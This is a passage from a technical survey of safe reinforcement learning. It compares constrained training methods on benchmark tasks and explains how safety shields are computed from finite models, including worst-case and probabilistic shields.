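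The strict cut-off makes the differences in safety look larger than they are. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3. P3O failed seven tests, but never by more than 4, whereas PPO's cost on the easiest humanoid speed-limit task was 1,153. If a designer can set the training budget slightly below the real limit, P3O's small overruns may not matter much.

P3O's record during training is worse. It learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight easy-level tasks. However, of the four methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues tracked, it had the largest total overrun on all but one task. This makes it a poor choice for a robot that has to learn outside a simulator.

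A method's score can depend heavily on who runs it, as with PPOSauté. *Saute RL*, which introduced the approach, reports an average cost of 0.22 on its own Car Goal task, against 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian. In CRAX, the PPO version exceeded the cost budget in three quarters of the tests. The outcome depended largely on the discount applied to the remaining budget. On the easiest Goal and Push tasks, a discount of 0.95 led to costs above 80, while 0.999 kept the cost at 4 or below but made the reward negative.

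### Seeds and settings

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight easy-level tasks to find out how many runs a fair comparison needs. With three seeds, the margins of error overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the methods was unclear. The margins narrowed only slowly beyond five seeds.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5% of the average score for the Goal and Circle tasks but about 30% for pushing a block, walking on six legs and stepping around marked zones. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because an occasional run fails to learn anything useful. Ten seeds can therefore separate two methods that differ by 20% on the Goal task, but probably not on the Push task. The 2019 gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods was large enough to be credible with three seeds,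 especially as it recurred across many environments. Smaller gaps in papers that used three seeds are less reliable.

More seeds don't help if a method is running with poor settings. PPO has a setting called the clip, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. It has nothing to do with safety. The main CRAX comparison used 0.3, and Tomilin and colleagues also tried 0.1 in shorter runs of the easiest Push task:

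| Method | Reward at clip 0.3 | Reward at clip 0.1 | Cost at clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | Does not use the clip | 24.2 (own default) |

FOCOPS went from first place to last. Tuning one of its own settings in longer runs raised its reward to 71.2, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The number of wins in the main comparison therefore depends partly on a default value that the researchers took from software for unconstrained walking tasks.

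The safety scores varied less than the rewards. On the Goal and Push tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one of the settings tested. CRAX therefore provides better evidence that these methods can keep to a budget than about which one earns the most reward.

### Learning from images

All those results come from agents that read positions and distances directly from sensors. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 by 64 pixel images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy, not even PPO, which had no constraint. The agents failed there because they couldn't learn the task at all, not specifically because they had to do it safely.

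The other three tasks were Goal, Push and Circle at the easiest level. Every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with sensor readings, and even less with a camera that watched the robot from outside. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within budget, so they gave up reward without reliably becoming safer.

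### A budget of zero

Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian lost considerably more reward when its budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it gained when the budget was raised from 25 to 35. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) set the budget to zero for ten standard methods.

The Lagrangian update fails when d = 0. The weight then changes by η times the average cost, which is never negative, so the weight can rise but never fall. If it starts low, the policy is unsafe for a long time. If it climbs too high, the policy stays overcautious.

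CPO has a different problem, which is that it stays in its recovery step and ignores reward as long as there is any cost it cannot remove in one update. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny example, comparable to a robot outside a narrow corridor. Driving through carefully is safe and earns a reward, but the robot still sometimes drives carelessly inside. Learning to drive carefully and avoiding the corridor would both reduce cost, but CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter, because entering is still risky at the time. The robot ends up safe but earns less reward than it could have. In the Circle task with the Car robot, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction that would increase reward, or pointed away from it.

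At each update, Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, estimates the largest reduction in safety cost available within the permitted change to the policy, and requires a fixed fraction β of it. If the cost could fall by 8 and β is 0.75, it must fall by 6, and the algorithm uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. With β = 1, the idealised update is the same as CPO's. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that exact updates with β below 1 reach the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. The version that trains neural networks only approximates those updates.

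They tested the methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. Instead of relying on average cost, they counted the episodes with no violation at all. They also calculated a safe reward, which counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero. The results for one easier task and one harder one were:

| Method | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Point Goal: safe reward |
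|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 91% | 0.96 | 81% | −1.8 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| P3O | 94% | 7.1 | 64% | −0.02 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |

On the Goal task, the safest methods in the table earned little or no reward. A negative score means the robot moved away from its goals overall. SB-TRPO strikes a better balance between reward and safety. Its lead over PPO-Lagrangian in safe reward is well within the variation between seeds, but its advantage in violation-free episodes is more convincing.

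SB-TRPO violated the constraint in about a third of its Goal episodes. Its average cost was 18, so it would have passed the usual test, which allows a budget of 25. All of that cost came from the episodes with violations, which therefore averaged about 56 unsafe steps each.

When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget to 15, the standard methods became much less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks at a budget of zero. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect every method of this kind, and recommend adding a separate safeguard when the trained policy is in use.

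## Shields computed from a finite model

On the harder benchmark tasks, no constrained training method came close to zero violations. A shield can reach zero if someone supplies a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute such a shield automatically from a rule that the system must always obey and a coarse model of how its surroundings can behave. The model has a finite number of states, so a program can work through all of them before training begins.

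### A rule for a water tank

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way not known beforehand, so the agent has to learn which levels require less energy.

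Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The third line requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. Unlike a limit on each step's cost, which applies to one step at a time, the last two lines apply to several steps in a row.

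The method accepts only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. "The tank will eventually be full" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove it false.

A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record the information needed to check the rule. For the valve, this information is its setting and whether it must keep that setting for two more seconds, one more, or none. This gives six states, plus an error state for when the rule is broken.

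### A coarse model of the tank

The second ingredient is the model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It keeps only what the rule mentions, so it leaves out the heater and the energy bill. The level, in whole litres, falls by 0 or 1 each second while the valve is closed and rises by 0, 1 or 2 while it is open. The model needs no probabilities. It may include behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

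The program combines the automaton with the model, so each state records both the valve's situation and the water level. The result has 602 states, which fits six valve situations times a hundred water levels, plus one state for a broken rule and one for a tank whose behavior has departed from the model.

### Playing against the worst case

The program finds which of these states are safe by treating the task as a game. The agent controls the valve, and an imaginary opponent controls the flow of water within the limits of the model. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always keep the rule, whatever the opponent does. This region is the safe set for the model rather than the real tank.

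As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the computation starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards. It adds any state in which the opponent can answer every action by the agent with a move that leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The states outside the final set are the winning region. The computation time is proportional to the size of the model.

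The tank fails at a level of 100. If the valve is open and must stay open for one more second, a level of 98 is unsafe, because 2 litres may flow in while nothing flows out. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds, 96 is unsafe, because the level may reach 98 with one second still to go. Opening a closed valve at 94 is also unsafe, because the level may reach 96 after the first second with two seconds still to go. Opening it at 93 is safe, because the level rises at worst to 95, 97 and then 99, when the agent can close the valve. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93.

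The same reasoning gives the lower limit. With the valve closed, the tank can lose 1 litre per second for three seconds, so the shield allows the valve to close only when the tank level is 4 or above.

| Seconds the valve must still keep its setting | Highest safe level with the valve open | Lowest safe level with the valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 (about to switch) | 93 | 4 |

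The shield blocks closing the valve at level 3 because the model allows an outflow of 1 litre in each of the three seconds. Closing it would do no harm if nobody drew water.

The finished shield is a lookup table that lists, for each state, the actions that keep the system in the winning region however the water level changes. Between levels 4 and 93, the agent can switch the valve freely once it has kept its last setting for three seconds, which leaves plenty of room to learn to save energy.

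### Before or after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield as both a pre-shield and a post-shield. If the tank is at level 95 with the valve closed, a pre-shield lets the agent choose only "close", while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice of "open" with "close".

A post-shield works with a policy that has already finished training, and the policy doesn't need any information about the shield. By default, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be a poor choice for the task. The agent can instead submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. It chooses an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions and lets it choose among them. PPO and deep Q-learning, a common method for choosing among a fixed set of actions,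 both have versions that accept such a list.

With a post-shield, the designer also has to decide whether to penalise the agent for a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may choose unsafe actions even with a penalty, so the shield has to stay on after training.

They also assume that the agent can observe the shield's state. An agent that sees only the water level cannot tell why "close" is sometimes available at level 50 and sometimes not. If it also sees how long the valve must keep its setting, it can tell why and plan around the restriction.

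### What the proofs assume

The proof of correctness applies the induction argument from the robot and the pillar to the combined model. The tank must start in the winning region. By definition, every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the tank inside it, whatever the opponent does, so the shield always has a safe action available.

This guarantee holds only while the real tank behaves as the model allows. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, because a controller only has to work in the conditions it was designed for. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at level 93 can bring the tank to 102, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The guarantee also depends on the shield receiving the true water level. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked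 "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation using moves that the model allows. For any blocked action, they construct another environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which each of those moves has a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later. Someone who knows only the model can't rule out that this is the real environment, so a shield that guarantees safety has to block the action.

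"As little as possible" is therefore relative to the model. Suppose the real tank always loses at least half a litre per second. Opening the valve at level 94 would then be safe, because it would add at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, but a shield based on the original model still forbids it. A designer who is unsure of the outflow must assume the wider range to keep the guarantee, which leaves the agent less freedom.

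### Four kinds of task

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on gridworlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank, and no agent with a shield broke its rule.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | Faster |
| 15×9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Usually faster |
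| Car driving around a block | Don't hit walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | Not reported | About the same |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 second | Faster |

In the smaller grid, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. An agent with no shield but a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward. In the larger grid, only the agent that gave a post-shield a ranking of three actions, and received no penalties for rejected ones, found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or were penalized for rejected actions took a worse route. A shield's design can therefore affect performance even when every version is safe.

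The car example shows that a coarse model can be enough for a shield. Each step, the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so its turning radius is about 23 pixels. The shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. This gives the car enough room to turn away, so the shield doesn't need the exact distance. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

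In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator. Shielding a real submarine with imperfect instruments would be much harder. The gridworld models were also exact copies of the grids. Zero violations under these conditions show that the method and its code work, but provide little evidence about what happens when the model is slightly wrong. The results on learning speed are more informative because the proofs don't guarantee faster learning.

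*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a drone that delivers packages on a grid. The shield treated a second drone as an opponent trying to collide with the delivery drone. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

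### Models are laborious and grow quickly

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable because, if safe actions depend on the state, the agent can't know which actions are safe without some information about the environment.

Somebody usually has to write this model by hand and decide what to leave out. If they omit a feature that matters for safety, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Each irrelevant feature they include multiplies the number of states. Computing the shield takes time proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Two tanks that share a supply pipe would need about 600 × 600 = 360,000 states, and three would need about 216 million. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle environments with billions of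 states, which may still be far too few for real applications.

The standard benchmarks are hard to express as finite models. Dividing each of the 60 sensor readings in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task into only ten levels would produce 10⁶⁰ states. A practical model would have to use the robot's position, heading and speed instead, and account for hazards whose positions change from one episode to the next.

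The problem is worse when the agent can't observe the whole state. The shield then has to track the set of states the system might be in, and a grid of 64 squares has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such sets. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the grid into parts and compute a shield for each. A quadrant of 16 squares has only 65,535 possible sets, although each part must also include the neighbouring squares that the agent could move into. Their method produced shields for environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle, but it requires a task that divides naturally into parts.

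A model can also become wrong after the shield is deployed. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, since running it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

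When such an event occurs, their system pauses the agent and uses a logic-learning program to weaken the assumption that failed. If no shield can satisfy the rules under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the rules too. The system then computes a new shield. In tests on the mine pump and *Seaquest*, the agents followed the specification perfectly and earned close to the best possible reward. People can also read the repaired rule and see what has changed. However, the system repairs the shield only after an assumption has failed, and the new shield may enforce a weaker rule than the designer wanted.

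Other methods try to reduce manual work by learning the model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes work that builds an approximate safety model from observations while the policy trains, and notes that provable safety still requires a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for some uncertainty by computing a shield that must work in a set of possible environments.

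### Computing the shield along the way

A shield that covers every state includes many that the agent never visits. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that runs shortly before each decision and analyses only the states the agent could encounter soon afterwards.

One shield computed from a finite model was tested on a two-player version of *Snake*. Each snake moves through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut off its opponent. It can choose a direction only at crossings. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield builds a small model of the steps after the next crossing, including every route the opponent might take. It then calculates how likely each exit is to lead to a collision and blocks the riskier ones.

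Each computation took at most a second when looking up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest computation took about three. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield, built for a similar game, that looked only 10 steps ahead but took a notebook computer about six hours to compute in advance. The games differ, so the comparison is rough.

In one experiment, a simple agent trained with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, and it never lost a training game through a collision. Afterwards it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, compared with 54 for an agent that trained and played without one. Part of that lead comes from the shield's help during those 100 games, so the figures don't show that the shielded agent learned a better policy.

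This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The tank's shield keeps the system safe forever, whereas this one can't detect a trap beyond its horizon. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, which limits how far the designer can extend the horizon. The computing time also has no fixed upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait for a late answer. A service robot in a corridor can stop and wait, but a drone in a strong wind may not be able to.

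### When the rule changes

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles that it must avoid as it moves. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that sees only a square area around itself, which their coarsest model divides into 20 × 20 cells. Any combination of the 400 cells could contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Computing a new shield from scratch at each step is slow.

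Their solution is to prepare one small shield per cell, which only keeps the robot away from that cell. When the robot sees obstacles, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can create dead ends. If one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn, the robot has no allowed action. The program therefore removes every action that could lead to such a state, and repeats this until no dead ends remain.

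Preparing the small shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest model and 19 minutes for the finest. In 70 randomly generated navigation problems for each model, combining the small shields during operation was up to five times as fast as computing a shield from scratch. Combining them still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, while the simulated robot moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so a real robot would have to slow down or stop until the computation finished.

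The robot also can't see beyond its field of view, so the shield treats the edge of the visible area as a wall and permits only movements after which the robot can stay inside that area indefinitely. If a newly visible obstacle makes it impossible to compute a valid shield for the robot's current position, the previous shield remains in use. This is safe because the obstacles don't move, so the area that the previous shield relied on is still free. In the simulations, the robot never collided with an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck.

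### Switching the shield on only where necessary

A shield can also take a lot of computation to run. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple navigation task called Particle World. They trained more than 250 agents and selected the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but for each one, a program that checks neural networks mathematically found inputs that would make it steer into a wall.

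Adding a shield eliminated collisions, but running the agent took 31 to 40 times as long. The shield ran a slow check on every action, although it changed only 5% to 11% of them.

To avoid these checks, the researchers analyse the trained policy beforehand. A program divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate where the policy is safe. A slower program then tries to prove that the policy is safe throughout each region that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe. At run time, the shield is active only outside the proven regions, so the guarantee still covers every input.

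In Particle World, this shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the agents ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. That is a clear improvement, but still a large slowdown for a machine that has to react quickly. In a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. But the researchers skipped the proofs for this task to save time, so the safety of the unshielded regions was checked only by sampling.

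The proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster, and they apply only to the specific neural network they were computed for. Every training update changes the network and would require new proofs, so the method suits a finished policy much better than one that is still learning.

### Tempest and MiniGridSafe

Few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the difficulty of writing models. Their program Tempest could already compute shields, but it ran from the command line, and users had to extract the resulting table and connect it to their own training code, usually written in Python.

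The 2026 release adds TempestPy, a Python library that computes the shield and attaches it to a task through Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. TempestPy supports pre-shields and post-shields. If no action is safe enough, its pre-shield allows the least dangerous ones.

Pranger and Könighofer extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of gridworlds, to create MiniGridSafe. It adds slippery floors, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other moving characters. It can also translate each of its worlds into PRISM, the modelling language that Tempest reads, so the model automatically matches the task and the user doesn't have to know PRISM.

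In one of the example worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Without one, it never learned to avoid the adversary well, and its reward stayed low. In another world, with slippery tiles next to lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With shields that allowed a small risk, it fell in only a few times. Both comparisons used five runs per setting.

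Tempest stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to store the states more compactly and to add automatic translation for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator. Translation is easy for MiniGridSafe because the program that runs a gridworld already contains all its rules. For a physical robot, an engineer has to work out its rules, including how far the wheels can slip and how late the brakes can respond.

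## Shields where some risk is unavoidable

The water tank's shield treats every possible event, however unlikely, as a move by an opponent. Suppose a robot on a wet ledge has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping off at every step, whether it walks or stands still. The opponent can answer every action with a slip, so no state is in the winning region and the shield cannot allow any action. If instead the robot can avoid all risk, but only by staying at its charging station, a worst-case shield keeps it there.

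When some risk is unavoidable, designers set a limit on the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving taxi whose chance of hitting another car must stay below 0.5%. To enforce such a limit, a shield needs a model of how likely each outcome of each action is. The limit covers the whole journey, but the shield has to decide about one action at a time.

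### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues proposed the delta-shield. For each available action, a program calculates the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

δ · (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 2%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. A δ of 1 allows only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 allows everything.

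This relative test always allows the safest action, so the agent always has something to do. A fixed limit on each action's risk doesn't ensure that, because every available action may exceed it, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. But the relative test is loosest where the danger is greatest. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a δ of 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

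The program also has to limit how far ahead it looks. Over unlimited time, the probability of failure is often 1 whatever the agent does, which would make the comparison useless. Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead.

The researchers tested the shield on *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behavior by watching them in small mazes. They left the dots out of the shield's model because dots don't affect safety, which reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². During 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent never won, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead,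 which was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded.

### How acceptable steps add up

A delta-shield evaluates each action without regard to the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a robot crosses a building in three stages. In each of the first two, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a fall. In the third, it cannot avoid a 10% chance of a fall. The limit on the risk of a fall over the whole trip is 20%.

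| Shortcuts taken | Probability of a fall | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Yes |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | Yes |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | No |

At the first stage, the shortcut has a risk of 19% if the robot is careful afterwards, and the detour has a risk of 10%. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows the shortcut because half of 19% is less than 10%. If the robot reaches the second stage, the two risks are the same as before, so the shield allows the second shortcut as well. A robot that takes both shortcuts exceeds the limit, although the shield approved every step.

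Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still make failure highly likely. They considered evaluating each action as if the agent would behave as badly as possible afterwards, but such a shield might be too restrictive or allow no action at all.

Another remedy is to divide the total risk among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step a risk budget, and the budgets add up to no more than the overall limit. The shield lets the policy act only if a safe backup policy could take over afterwards with a probability of failure below that step's budget. Otherwise the backup policy acts. This keeps the total risk within the limit, provided the backup policy alone would meet it from the start. But a fixed division can leave some of the permitted risk unused. If each of the first two stages in the building has a budget of 10%, the shield blocks both shortcuts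 because either one leaves the robot with a risk of 19%, even though taking one would have been within the overall limit.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

The water tank's shield prevents every violation and, relative to its model, never interferes with a policy that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always combine safety with non-interference when the designer allows some risk. For any limit on the probability of a violation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone.

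In one example, a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor offers one action that never leads to a crash and one that always does. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5.

| Choice in the left corridor | Choice in the right corridor | Probability of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Crash | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Crash | 0.5 | Yes |
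| Crash | Crash | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and its policy chooses to crash. The shield has to allow this, because blocking it would interfere with the policy in the second row, which is within the limit. The shield must then block a crash in the right corridor, or the policy in the last row would crash every time. But blocking that crash interferes with the policy in the third row, which is also within the limit.

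The limit depends on all the paths the robot might have taken, but the shield has data only on the path the robot actually takes. Even a complete record of the current run covers only one corridor, and the shield also needs information about what the policy would do in the other. If the limit is zero, the shield can block a crash in either corridor without that information, because any such crash would break the limit by itself.

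### Assumptions about the paths not taken

Since a shield can't observe the other paths, it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the policy would act as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the policy has taken:

extra risk = sum over steps of p · (risk of the policy's choice − lowest possible risk)

Here p is the probability of reaching that step along the current path. The shield allows a choice as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start.

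In the building, the robot can take 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points of extra risk. The first shortcut uses 9 points. The second would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks it. But the optimistic shield fails in the corridors. A crash in either one uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the permitted amount, so the shield allows both, and a policy that chooses both crashes every time. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the choices on the current path.

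The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other path. At first it allows only the safest actions, and it allows riskier ones once the policy's choices have been safe enough to bring even the worst case within the limit. It therefore keeps every policy within the limit, but in the corridors it blocks both crashes. It never blocks a choice if every policy consistent with the choices so far is safe.

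The two shields also give different results for a policy that takes the first shortcut in the building half of the time. The optimistic shield allows it because the overall risk is 14.5% if the robot is careful from then on. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the overall risk is 23.05% if the robot always takes the second shortcut.

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. A saturated shield enforces the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. In the corridors, one such shield allows a crash only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows a crash probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, for an overall maximum of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None of them is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated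 shield always exists but give no general method for computing one exactly.

### Building a shield from experience

One practical method approaches a saturated shield gradually. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations and the policy's choices in them. For each choice, a program checks whether the shield could also allow it and still keep the worst possible policy within the limit. If so, the program adds the choice to the shield's allowed actions.

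The order of the log affects which risks the shield allows. If the log begins with a crash in the left corridor, the shield allows it and must then reject every later crash on the right, even if a crash on the right would have been more useful. A designer can filter the log so that unhelpful choices don't use up the permitted risk.

The shield can also start without a log and learn from the policy as the policy acts. It then blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode onwards. The shield must wait until the episode ends to update. If it changed mid-episode, it might permit the left crash in runs that go left and the right crash in runs that go right, and the robot would crash every time.

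Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management task in which a battery must not run out too soon. Each task had three limits and three agents: one that ignored safety, a cautious one, and one that acted at random. The following results are for the smaller drone task with the agent that ignored safety and a failure limit of 20%:

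| Shield | Choices allowed | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 24.0% |
| Worst-case | 20.7% | 0% |
| Additive delta-shield | About 100% | 24.0% |
| Built while acting | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Built from a log, without memory of earlier steps | 23.9% | 5.4% |

The additive delta-shield uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The original delta-shield, which used the ratio, behaved exactly like the worst-case shield because every task had a policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative, and the optimistic shield was no better than the additive delta-shield.

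In the power management task, with a failure limit of 1%, the additive delta-shield let the agent that ignored safety fail 47.9% of the time. The shield built from a log kept failures to 1.0%, but it allowed only 79.2% of choices, barely more than the worst-case shield's 77.1%. The delta-shield sometimes did better, as in the larger drone task, where the limit was 20%. It allowed 91.5% of choices there with a failure rate of 13.9%, while the shield built from a log allowed 74.3%. The delta-shield met that limit by luck, since its design doesn't enforce one.

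These results support the new shields for tasks in which accepting some risk is useful. They are weaker evidence for tasks in which risk is unavoidable, because a zero-risk policy was always available. Computing demands were modest on models of up to about 87,000 states. The shield built from a log usually came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

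### Asking the policy to divide its risk

Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to shields that use only what the policy has done so far. A shield can do better if the policy must also output how it will divide its risk, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The policy starts with a violation budget, the probability of failure that it may still incur. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, does not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least the upper bound that the shield has calculated for the risk from that state under the safest behaviour.

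In the corridor example, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it can assign 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, which allows a crash only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each and crash half of the time in both. Crashing every time would require a budget of 1 in each corridor, and their average would exceed 0.5. The shield can therefore accept every safe policy and reject the unsafe one. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' theorem because the policy divides its budget before the shield has to evaluate a single path.

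Two more methods add safety information to the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees a limit on the probability of failure throughout learning, but the designer must know the probabilities that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a known model. Its budget is an expected discounted cost, and the conditions it enforces hold only approximately.

### Assuming the worst probabilities

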